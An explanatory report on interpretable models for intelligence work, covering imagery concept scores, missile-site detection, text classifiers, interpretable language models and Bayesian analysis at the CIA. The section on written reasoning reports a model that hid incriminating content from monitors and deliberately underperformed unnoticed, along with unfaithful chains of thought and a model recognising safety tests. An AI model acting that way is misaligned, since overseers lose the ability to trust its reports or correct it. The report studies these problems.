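Each image covers about four square kilometres, and after the system shrinks it for the model, a gas storage sphere may be only two or three pixels wide. Aperture also zooms in to capture such features. The model selects the quarter of the image most likely to contain the feature, and Aperture enlarges that quarter and repeats the process until it reaches a suitable scale. Four rounds take 5 calls to the model, whereas checking every crop would take 341. The final concept score is weighted 75 per cent towards the full image and 25 per cent towards the close-up.

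| Method, all using Gemma 4 | Macro F1, % |
|---|---|
| Ask directly for the type of site | 70.4 |
| Concepts, close-ups only | 55.1 |
| Concepts, full image only | 78.6 |
| Concepts, full image and close-ups (Aperture) | 80.2 |
| Trained concept network, familiar countries | 84.5 |
| Trained concept network, unfamiliar country | 68.2 |

The same language model was about ten points more accurate with concepts than with a direct question. With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score rose from 90.1 to 95.7. On a second set of satellite images, the gain with Gemma was only about three points. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary network trained on labelled images, which would be the natural choice for an agency with many labelled examples.

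The last two rows show that a trained network can do worse in a new region. When Mondal and colleagues trained the network on two countries and tested it on the third, its score fell by 16 points, although the score of a variant that used stated confidence fell less, to 74.4. Aperture used no training data from the three countries, but its feature descriptions were tailored to each country, which an agency could do only for places it knows something about.

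It is less clear that Aperture's concept scores measure the named features. Mondal and colleagues digitally erased three characteristic parts from each of 90 images, one after another. The score for the correct type fell by an average of 0.04 after the first erasure and 0.43 after all three, compared with 0.03 and 0.36 when they asked for the type directly. For steelworks, Aperture's score fell by only 0.06 after all three. A small fall is reasonable while other features remain visible, but the language model may also be using the general look of the site to answer questions about individual parts.

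Being able to edit the concepts in plain language is a clear advantage. Mondal and colleagues tested this on 100 sites where brick kilns had changed to a cleaner design. When they added the new design's visible features to the descriptions, the average score for the conversion rose from 0.34 to 0.73 without retraining. An agency could do the same when a foreign army adopts a new launcher layout. It would also have to test the new description on unchanged sites, because a description that fitted every kiln would have passed the kiln test too.

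### Camouflage and decoys

A concept score can describe the image accurately and still be wrong about the site, because an inflatable launcher looks like a launcher and a radar under netting may leave no visible trace. Neither design solves this problem, but a readable last step lets an analyst correct for errors she knows about. Suppose the fictional network gives a site 1.8 points for revetments, 1.8 for a radar and 2.7 for a ring of launchers, resulting in a probability of 91 per cent. If a source reports that the launchers are inflatable, she can remove their points, and the probability falls to 40 per cent.

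She should not stop there, because an army that places decoys probably has something nearby to protect, and the network has no concept for that. Camouflage is harder to adjust for, because a low score for "radar" could mean that the ground is bare or that a net covers it, and the points would be the same either way.

### Readable rules over detected objects

An agency can also separate finding objects from deciding what they indicate together. A black-box model finds launchers and vehicles, and a rule that anyone can read combines the detections. Testing works well for the first step, as in the earlier example of counting vehicles. Military sites are much rarer, so there are fewer examples to test on and a readable rule is more valuable.

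Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China that contained 16 known sites. They note that a detector with 99 per cent accuracy would make about 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, because it classifies so many small image tiles. They trained one network on 101 whole sites elsewhere in China, and others to find components: launch pads, missiles, and the vehicles that carry and fire them. They then tried more than 200 ways of using the components to filter the first network's candidates.

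| Method | Sites found, of 16 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-site network alone | 16 | 338 |
| Threshold on the number of launch pads | 13 | 9 |
| Neural network over all raw detections | 15 | 11 |
| Neural network over counts of distinct objects | 16 | 39 |

The launch-pad rule fits in one line and removes 97 per cent of the false alarms, but it misses three sites. A small neural network that combined the components found two more sites but also produced two more false alarms. With only 16 sites, that difference could easily be due to chance. All the filtered results are probably too optimistic, because Cannaday and colleagues tested 200 combinations on these same sites and picked the best.

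They also ranked the candidates using weighted scores. Experts gave launch pads a weight of 4, groups of launch vehicles 2, and single vehicles, missiles and the whole-site score 1 each. The average position of the real sites in the list improved from 63rd to 16th. A perfect list, with the 16 sites at the top, would have an average of 8.5. Equal weights did nearly as well, at 18th, so most of the improvement came from detecting the components rather than from the experts' weights.

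Bénard and colleagues applied their additive concept model to the output of a detector on xView, a collection of overhead images in which some cars are only a few pixels wide. The detector draws a box around each object, and the concept model uses the object and its surroundings to label it a vehicle, aircraft or boat. For one car, the main evidence was the road around it and a "white blurry shape on darker background". With about five concepts per class, the concept model's labels matched the detector's 90 per cent of the time, though this does not measure how often they were correct. If the agency uses the concept model's label, the concepts are the actual grounds for it. If it keeps the detector's label and shows the concepts with it, they become a post-hoc explanation, and in about one case in ten they support a different label.

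Separating the steps also makes it easier to change sensors. A launcher looks different in a radar image, so the agency would need a new detector, but a rule about launch pads and vehicles could stay almost the same. Cannaday and colleagues proposed combining detections from optical and radar images as future work. The rule still can't recover an object that the detector missed, and analysts who review only the flagged sites will never learn about it. To find such misses, the agency would have to check a random sample of the rejected candidates by eye.

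## Interpretable alternatives for text and speech

An agency can split some language tasks the way Cannaday and colleagues split the search for missile sites, using a black box to pick out facts and a readable rule to combine them. This works when the output is one of a few fixed categories, such as "send to the sanctions desk" or "ignore". It doesn't work for translations, summaries or open-ended assessments, which no short rule can produce.

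### Counting words

The simplest interpretable text classifier turns documents into tabular data, with one row per document and one column per word. Software then fits a sparse model that gives points to a few dozen words and ignores the rest. A model for detecting sanctions evasion in company emails might add two points for "relabel" and subtract two for "newsletter". Anyone can read the whole list and notice an absurd entry. Ribeiro and colleagues needed LIME to discover that their classifier of religious discussions relied on the header word "Posting", but a list like this would have shown it.

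Word lists can separate shipping emails from football gossip, but they ignore word order, so "relabel the crates, do not burn them" scores the same as "burn the crates, do not relabel them". They also miss a sender who writes "call them farm equipment on the form". The agency needs a new list for every language.

### Set questions and a scoring rule

A language model handles paraphrase much better. Designers can write a few yes-or-no questions for the model to answer about each document, quoting the relevant passage. A scoring rule or a small decision tree then makes the decision from the answers alone. Suppose an email reads, "Please put the pumps down as farm equipment. Delta Trading will pay you, not us." A fictional rule with the same formula and offset of −4 as the earlier vetting form might score it as follows.

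| Question | Points | Answer | Passage quoted | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sender ask for a false description of the goods? | 3 | Yes | "put the pumps down as farm equipment" | 3 |
| Will a company outside the deal pay? | 2 | Yes | "Delta Trading will pay you, not us" | 2 |
| Does the sender ask a ship to turn off its tracking signal? | 3 | No | None | 0 |

The total is 5, which gives a 73 per cent chance of sanctions evasion. An analyst who knows that Delta Trading is the buyer's parent company can change the second answer to "no", and the probability falls to 27 per cent.

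The extraction step is still a black box, but the analyst can check each answer against the email in a few seconds, and the agency can measure the error rate for each question separately. Wrong "yes" answers are easier to catch because the quoted passage won't support them, while someone has to read a random sample of documents in full to find wrong "no" answers. Short lists of questions are safer. If the model answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets every answer right for 86 per cent of documents with three questions, but for only 36 per cent with 20.

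An answer can also depend on details the question doesn't ask about. For example, the model might be more likely to flag a description as false when the sender is in a sanctioned country. The agency can test for this by changing the country in some emails and asking the question again.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes Text Bottleneck Models, which automate much of this design by having language models propose or refine the concepts. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, object to the number of queries this requires. Asking 476 questions separately about each of 560,000 documents would take about 267 million queries. A rule with three questions would take far fewer, and one query per document could cover all three.

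Speech adds another black box because software must first transcribe the recording. If it transcribes "don't ship" as "ship", the language model may quote a sentence that nobody said, so the analyst has to check the recording as well as the transcript. Speaker identification is harder to divide into checkable parts because the software compares two voices and returns a similarity score, with no passage to quote. An agency can test the software on recordings of known speakers if it has enough of them in the right language and with similarly poor telephone audio.

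### Concept-bottleneck language models

Sun and colleagues avoid the millions of queries by training the concepts into the classifier, as in the image networks of the previous section. They build it in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each category, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
2. A small model measures how similar each training document is to each concept.
3. Software sets a concept's score to zero if the concept belongs to a different category from the document.
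4. A language model learns to predict the corrected scores.
5. A final layer learns how many points each concept should add to each category, and keeps most of them at or near zero.

The small model took about 1.6 hours to score the largest collections, whereas a language model took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 documents. The rest of the training took about as long as training an ordinary classifier. The table shows the percentage of test documents that each method classified correctly.

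| Method | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopaedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model labels the concepts | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Concept bottleneck without step 3 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Concept bottleneck with step 3 | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary black box | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

The full version is almost as accurate as the black box. Set questions can probably do better than the first row shows, because Sun and colleagues labelled only 1,000 documents per collection for that row.

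Step 3 explains much of the success, but it makes the concept scores less trustworthy. If a diner praises the lobster but complains about the bill in a positive review, the software marks "overpriced" as absent because that concept belongs to negative reviews. This in effect builds concept leakage into the training labels.

Another experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. When they removed "overpriced" from the model, it reclassified 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model found a clear complaint about prices in 79 per cent of them. In the other 564 reviews, the "overpriced" score may have been measuring general unhappiness, although the second model could have missed some complaints.

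Sun and colleagues also built a version that writes text. A strict bottleneck may discard information that its concepts don't cover, as the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so they added a layer of unnamed features beside the named concepts. They trained this layer to contain as little information about those concepts as possible. When they turned up the concept for one of the four news topics, the model wrote about that topic 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent without the extra training.

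The effect on fluency varied. Sun and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability. On Yelp reviews the perplexity was 13.0, against 6.6 for an ordinary model, but on encyclopaedia entries it was slightly lower than the ordinary model's. They consider such differences unimportant. A bigger limitation is that four topics explain very little of what a news article says. An analyst could see that a sentence was about sport but not why the model named a particular winner.

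### A model with 33,000 concepts

Steerling-8B has far more named concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced it in February 2026 as the first interpretable language model that could trace any piece of its output to the input, to concepts and to training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how the company built it. Software labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with over 33,000 concepts, and the model learned to predict those labels along with the text. Just before it picks a token, it calculates each candidate's score as a sum:

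score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each of the three parts is exact, so an analyst can see how much the concept "state elections" raised a word's score, and an engineer can turn the concept down without retraining the model. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

Madsen and colleagues tested Steerling-8B on seven standard benchmarks against six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent, and the other models averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. On a broad test of knowledge it scored 46.4, compared with 65.4 for Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024. Madsen and colleagues also trained a series of smaller models and found that adding concepts still reduced performance only slightly as the models grew. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the developer, and nobody has shown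 that it holds for a model as capable as the best ones of 2026.

The sum is readable, but a large neural network still determines how strongly each concept applies, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They also acknowledge that a concept labelled "sports" could contain hidden information about gender. The system links its output to training data by retrieving similar text, which doesn't establish that this text caused the output. An analyst should not cite the retrieved text as a source.

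### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the network itself interpretable. Most language models are transformers, neural networks in which nearly every unit connects to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest connection weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

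They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance, and called what was left a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One part detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part copies that information to the end of the text.

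Reading a circuit also revealed a fault in one model. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and when they tried one, the model got the brackets wrong. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is a good example of what Rudin hopes interpretable models will offer, though the problem was tiny.

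Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. Each of the three circuits they studied closely also took about a day of a researcher's time.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. But a person reading ten million explanations at one minute each would need more than 80 working years.

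### Translation, summary and open-ended analysis

None of these designs gives an agency an interpretable system that translates or analyzes text well enough to be useful. Engineers once built translation programs from dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, which a person could follow, but neural networks translate far better. A readable rule can crudely summarize reports by selecting the sentences that mention the most names on a list. Every sentence in the summary comes directly from a report, but the rule can't detect when two reports contradict each other.

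Steerling-8B can at least write a summary. If the summary has 400 tokens, its explanation contains up to 64,000 contributions from concepts, and only a fifth of those concepts have names. An analyst could look up why one surprising word appeared, but she couldn't read the explanation as a whole, and it wouldn't tell her why the summary left out a report. For these tasks, agencies have to choose between ordinary black boxes and people, and the practical question is how well they can check what a black box writes. (Language models that lay out an argument for an analyst to inspect belong with the argument maps of the next section.)

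### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model asked whether a company is a front might write that the company has no employees, shares an address with 40 other firms, and is therefore probably a front. Unlike a SHAP value, this text can affect the answer, because the model generates each new word from the words before it. But much of the model's computation never appears in the text, and ordinary training doesn't force the text to match it.

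Researchers can test whether the steps are faithful by adding a hint to the question, such as "a senior colleague thinks it is a front." If the answer changes to "yes" but the written reasoning mentions only the address, the model has left out what influenced it. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment of this kind, reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it.

Other tests change the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after someone corrupts a step, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

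The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for signs of it, such as a model justifying the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" to both "Is company A older than company B?" and "Is company B older than company A?", with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

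An unfaithful argument can still be sound. If the company really has no employees, that fact is evidence whether or not the model used it, and an analyst can check it in a public register. But she can't rely on the argument to show whether the model was biased, or to predict what it would conclude about another company.

Overseers also read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and researchers call the success of such checks monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what its reasoning contained and less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately did badly without the monitors noticing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation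 as calling the decrease "substantial".

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The results don't measure how faithfully Astra explains an ordinary answer about a front company. But they suggest that more capable models won't necessarily have more informative reasoning, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading that reasoning.

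### Looking inside the network

One such method reads the network's internal state. As a language model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, translate these numbers into words with a tool they call the Jacobian lens:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J*h*))

Here *h* is the list of numbers at one layer. The matrix *J* records how a small change at that layer affects the last layer, averaged over 1,000 samples of text. *W* is the model's own table for turning last-layer numbers into words, while norm and softmax rescale the values. The result is a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output, now or later.

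When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it output only the numbers, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done". In a more useful example, the model read search results that contained planted instructions, and the lens showed that the model had recognised them as suspicious. An agency whose opponents plant text for its software to read would want to know that. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing those signals could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

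The lens is still a post-hoc explanation of a black box. It reveals some of the ideas involved in an answer but not the steps that combined them. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. The basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Anthropic says the signals the lens reads play no part in most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts and writing grammatically. The lens might therefore show no sign of a wrong date in a summary.

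The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that US agencies prefer more interpretable systems for national security work and count a lack of understanding against a bid. It uses "interpretable" broadly enough to include black boxes that researchers can partly inspect. It concedes that nobody can yet reliably rank systems by interpretability, and cites a projection that reliably understanding their internals could take five to ten years.

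### Checking claims against their sources

Supporters of black boxes can reply that analysts don't need to understand a model that cites its sources. If a summary says that a brigade left its barracks on Tuesday and cites an intercepted call, the analyst can open the transcript and see whether it supports the claim. She would check a junior colleague's draft the same way, without needing to know how his brain produced it. This argument is strong for individual statements, because a correct citation justifies the claim even if the model drew on something else.

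Checking a summary's citations does not reveal what the summary left out. Suppose a model summarises 200 reports and cites 20, all of them correctly, to support the conclusion that an army is standing down. Three of the other 180 reports describe fuel trucks moving towards the border. An analyst could check every citation, find no mistakes and still be misled. If she also read 30 uncited reports chosen at random, she would have only about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three.

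She would do better to record a language model's answer to a set question, such as "does this report describe military movement?", for each of the 200 reports. She could then read every report marked "yes" that the summary didn't cite. If the model wrongly answered "no" for the fuel trucks, though, she would again have no passage to check.

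## Bayesian networks and argument maps as transparent models of intelligence reasoning

An analyst who finds reports of fuel trucks moving towards the border has to judge how much they raise the chance of an attack. There have been too few similar crises for software to learn this from past cases, but she can write down her reasoning in a form that other people can check. One such form is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their dependencies, with probabilities attached, from which software calculates the probability of a hypothesis. Another is an argument map, which sets out claims in sentences and shows which of them support or oppose a conclusion. Both are models of what analysts believe, so they can show how a conclusion follows from those beliefs but not that the beliefs are true.

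### Updating by odds

Let H be the hypothesis that a country plans to attack, and E a new piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of H in the light of E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same formula holds for "not H", the hypothesis that the country has no such plan. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E) and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

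The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the country plans to attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if the country doesn't. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it sounds.

An analyst initially puts the chance of attack at 5 per cent, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The analyst then receives three reports.

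| Indicator | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The army calls up reservists | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Field hospitals move forward | 3 | 12 to 19 | 39% |
| Diplomats send their families home | 2 | 24 to 19 | 56% |

A sceptical official can dispute any row and recalculate the rest on paper. But multiplying the ratios is correct only if the indicators are independent given that an attack is coming, and also given that none is. Reservists and field hospitals probably aren't independent, because an army that mobilises for a big exercise needs both. If those two reports have a joint ratio of 5 instead of 12, even with their individual ratios unchanged, the final odds are 10 to 19 and the probability is about 34 per cent. In ICD 203's terms, the judgement falls from "likely" to "unlikely".

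Reports can also share a source, and if that source is lying, a hundred reports are little better evidence than one. In 2005 a US presidential commission found that the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories had rested almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball.

### How a network records a shared cause

In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In the example above, the analyst can add a node for "large mobilisation" between the attack and its two military signs.

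| Node | Arrow comes from | Probability if that is true | Probability if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mobilisation | Planned attack | 100% | 19% |
| Reservists called up | Large mobilisation | 80% | 6% |
| Field hospitals move forward | Large mobilisation | 90% | 16% |
| Diplomats' families leave | Planned attack | 40% | 20% |

If the country plans to attack, the chance of seeing both military signs is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.19 × 0.72 for an exercise plus 0.81 × 0.06 × 0.16 for a coincidence, or about 0.145. Seeing both signs is therefore about 5 times as likely if the country plans to attack as if it doesn't. The ratio is still about 4 for the reservists alone and about 3 for the hospitals alone, so the network keeps the analyst's separate judgements and corrects only how they combine.

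The network also shows what evidence to collect next. If a spy in the army's headquarters confirmed the mobilisation beyond doubt, the probability of attack would rise only to 36 per cent, and further signs of mobilisation would not change it. To raise it further, analysts would need evidence that distinguishes an attack from an exercise, such as live ammunition leaving the depots.

### The CIA's trials

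The CIA began studying Bayesian methods in 1967, before modern Bayesian network software existed. Analysts estimated likelihood ratios, and a computer multiplied them. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives two reasons for the method's appeal. Some psychologists had found that people are better at judging single items of evidence than at combining them, so the method left the combining to mathematics. Analysts also had less need to defend their earlier positions, because they were judging the evidence and not the conclusion.

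A real crisis soon offered a test. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes how six senior analysts from six CIA offices estimated the chance of an attack in September. Their answers ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Each week they then did the following:

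1. Each analyst gave a fresh intuitive estimate.
2. Each listed the past week's events that had affected his opinion, such as the fact that no Soviet reservists had been called up.
3. The organisers merged these into one list and combined events that overlapped.
4. Each analyst estimated how likely it was that each event had really happened, and how likely it would have been with and without a coming attack.
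5. A version of Bayes' theorem turned these numbers into a new probability, which became the starting point for the next week.

The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probabilities were always lower than the intuitive ones, so an official would have done better to rely on the calculation. The sixth analyst had started at 85 per cent, and his calculated probabilities were even higher than his intuitive ones. All six were forecasting the same event, so this was in effect a single test, which a method that only lowered most people's estimates would also have passed.

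Fisk valued the method as a kind of accounting system and made no strong claim about accuracy. Before the trial, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts and had no record that could settle the matter. Afterwards, anyone could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant while another had treated it as a strong sign of peace. The analysts now knew what they disagreed about, though the dispute was no easier to resolve.

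### From experiment to regular reports

In late 1973 the CIA's Office of Political Research began weekly reports on whether North Vietnam would launch a major offensive. It later added series on possible Sino-Soviet and Arab-Israeli wars. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how analysts submitted items of evidence, a coordinator circulated the combined list without saying who had contributed what, and each analyst rated the items independently. The anonymity came from the Delphi technique, a method the RAND Corporation had developed for pooling expert opinion.

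In Schweitzer's example, an analyst gives a 10 per cent chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks such a remark 99 per cent likely if an attack is planned and 80 per cent likely if not, so the probability rises to 12 per cent. Ten such remarks, treated as independent, would raise it from 10 to about 48 per cent, even if the ministers were all repeating one another. When items overlapped, Schweitzer's office asked analysts to rate only one of them.

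None of the wars these reports tracked broke out during the tracking. Schweitzer believed that the calculations moved towards "no war" sooner than intuition did. The CIA's review (1974) of its Vietnam reports found that analysts' own opinions lagged one or two weeks behind the formula, and took this as a sign that the method overcame excessive caution. Analysts may also have simply got used to a number they saw every week. The review acknowledged that, without an offensive, nobody could know whether the method would have given early warning of one.

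Zlotnick had foreseen this difficulty. In tests on current events, as in forecasts of civil war, predicting no change is usually right, so an agency would need many trials to collect even a few surprises.

The reports showed where analysts disagreed. Those who followed supplies and troop movements rated the chance of a North Vietnamese offensive much higher than those who followed politics. Most analysts spent between half an hour and two hours a week taking part.

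Such models can misrepresent an analyst's reasoning if she settles on a conclusion first and then picks ratios to fit. The arithmetic is still correct, but the model is no more faithful to her reasoning than a bad post-hoc explanation is to a black box. The CIA's Vietnam charts showed each analyst's name beside his line, and most readers seemed to like this. Schweitzer later reported that named analysts had occasionally chosen their numbers to move the line where they wanted it. His office made the lines anonymous and gave analysts a separate, named chart for their hunches.

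### Evidence that was hard to rate

Some evidence did not fit a list of ratios because intelligence reports seldom mention that nothing happened. A quiet week might be good evidence of peace, but the CIA's review found that it left the calculated probability unchanged unless analysts made some allowance for it. Schweitzer's remedy was to ask how likely it was that only the reported events would occur if an attack was coming.

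Zlotnick describes a subtler problem from 1962, when President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. Kennedy hoped his warnings would deter the shipment, which would make it less likely. A mechanical analyst might treat the warnings only as evidence of a shipment and raise its probability, because Kennedy was more likely to give them if missiles were coming. In a modern network, the analyst can show that the warning partly caused the Soviet decision by drawing an arrow from the warning to the decision, which a list of ratios doesn't allow.

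Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish as to send missiles to Cuba tended to disbelieve refugees who said they had seen missiles there. A Bayesian network can include a separate node for a source's reliability. Suppose a sign is 80 per cent likely before an attack and 20 per cent likely otherwise, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If an informant reports the sign 90 per cent of the time when it is there and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't, his report has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9. The analyst must still estimate the informant's reliability, and she may rate him lower because she dislikes his news.

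### Why the numbers fell out of use

The surviving accounts suggest several reasons why the Bayesian reports fell out of use but don't settle which mattered most. The reports were three or more days old when readers received them, and in a crisis the analysts whose ratings mattered most would have been too busy to give any. The reports also depended on the support of the CIA's director, William Colby, who left office in January 1976. Heuer, who ran the CIA's methods unit, wrote in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (1978) that Colby's personal support had opened "many doors—and minds". Heuer expected narrative essays to remain the dominant form for estimates, because most of the variables in foreign policy can't be quantified.

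A related experiment at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) also lapsed. From January 1976 the DIA put percentages beside the judgements in some of its reports. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that the agency surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages. Marchio thinks one of the main reasons the percentages disappeared was that the officials who had pushed for them left, though the archival record is not yet definitive. Some analysts also worried that percentages would make hunches look more precise than they were. One CIA analyst came back from a statistics course and found that his office had no interest in applying it to political analysis.

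### Argument maps

A reader who distrusts the numbers may still want to check the reasoning, which an argument map lays out as a diagram. In 1913 the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published a method for charting the evidence in a trial. He gave each item a numbered symbol, with different shapes for testimony and circumstantial evidence, and drew lines to show what each one tended to prove. The charts were laborious to draw, and few lawyers adopted them. Around 2000 the philosopher Tim van Gelder and his colleagues in Melbourne revived the idea with software called Reason!Able, in which a user types claims into boxes and attaches reasons and objections to them.

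An argument map of the earlier example might contain this branch:

- **Conclusion:** The country is planning an attack.
  - **Reason:** Its army has moved field hospitals forward.
    - **Assumption:** It would not do this for an exercise.
      - **Objection:** It did so for last spring's exercise.

The map shows the same weakness as the network, and an official can see it without mathematics. But the map has no rule for how much the objection weakens the conclusion, or for weighing three reasons against two objections, so two people could agree on every box and still disagree about whether an attack is likely.

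The evidence for argument mapping comes mainly from teaching. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg et al., 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which one-semester university courses that used argument mapping raised critical-thinking scores by at most about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses. That is a useful gain for students, but it doesn't show that analysts who draw maps make more accurate forecasts.

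### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have more often taught Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method that Heuer devised and that the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) made widely known. The analyst lists all reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She works along each row, marking whether the item is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis, and then favours the one with the least evidence against it. The aim is to stop her from collecting support for the answer she already prefers.

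| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservists called up | C | C | I |
| Field hospitals move forward | C | C | I |
| Diplomats' families leave | C | I | I |
| No ammunition leaves the depots | I | C | C |
| **Inconsistent items** | **1** | **1** | **3** |

An argument map shows the reasons and assumptions behind one conclusion, whereas an ACH matrix compares several conclusions but leaves out the steps linking each item of evidence to each hypothesis. The matrix is good at exposing evidence that doesn't help distinguish between hypotheses. For example, an analyst excited by the field hospitals can see that they fit an exercise just as well.

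The count at the bottom is less helpful. It shows a tie between attack and exercise, but the matrix doesn't record that exercises are far more common than attacks. The families' departure counts as much as the missing ammunition, although an army can't fight without ammunition. Reservists and field hospitals count as two separate pieces of evidence against "neither", when they may be signs of one mobilisation. Some versions let analysts add weights, which helps with unequal evidence but not with the other two faults.

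In a 2018 study, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested whether ACH improves judgement. They compared intelligence analysts they had just trained in ACH with others from the same intake who used no particular method. The analysts judged the probabilities of several hypotheses in an invented problem with a known correct answer. The ACH group was better at rating which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate.

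Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use ACH or not, then examined their written work. Those trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people six cases with evidence from sources of varying reliability. The group using ACH gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those of a group that didn't use it.

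These experiments used short, artificial problems. Heuer designed ACH for long investigations in which an analyst may never think of the right hypothesis, and the experiments don't test whether it helps with that. But they give little reason to trust the matrix's ranking of hypotheses, even if a reader can easily follow it.

In the 2018 study, the researchers also adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts. Together these steps cut the average error by 61 per cent. An agency can do this without changing how anyone reasons, but the resulting average doesn't include an argument that an official could inspect.

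### Joining maps to probabilities

David Schum, an expert on evidence at George Mason University, wanted to combine argument maps with probabilities. He and the statistician Joseph Kadane drew Wigmore-style charts of the evidence in the 1921 murder trial of Sacco and Vanzetti and attached likelihoods to the links. Schum and the computer scientist Gheorghe Tecuci later developed software that helps intelligence analysts build such arguments.

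Their software breaks a hypothesis into smaller ones until each is simple enough to compare with evidence. The analyst rates each item's relevance and its credibility on a scale of words such as "likely" and "almost certain". Simple rules then carry the ratings up the map:

- An item is only as strong as the weaker of its two ratings. If the field hospitals would make an attack "almost certain" but the informant is only "likely" to be right, the report supports an attack at "likely".
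- If several smaller hypotheses must all be true, the weakest one sets the rating.
- If any one of several lines of argument would be enough, the strongest one sets the rating.

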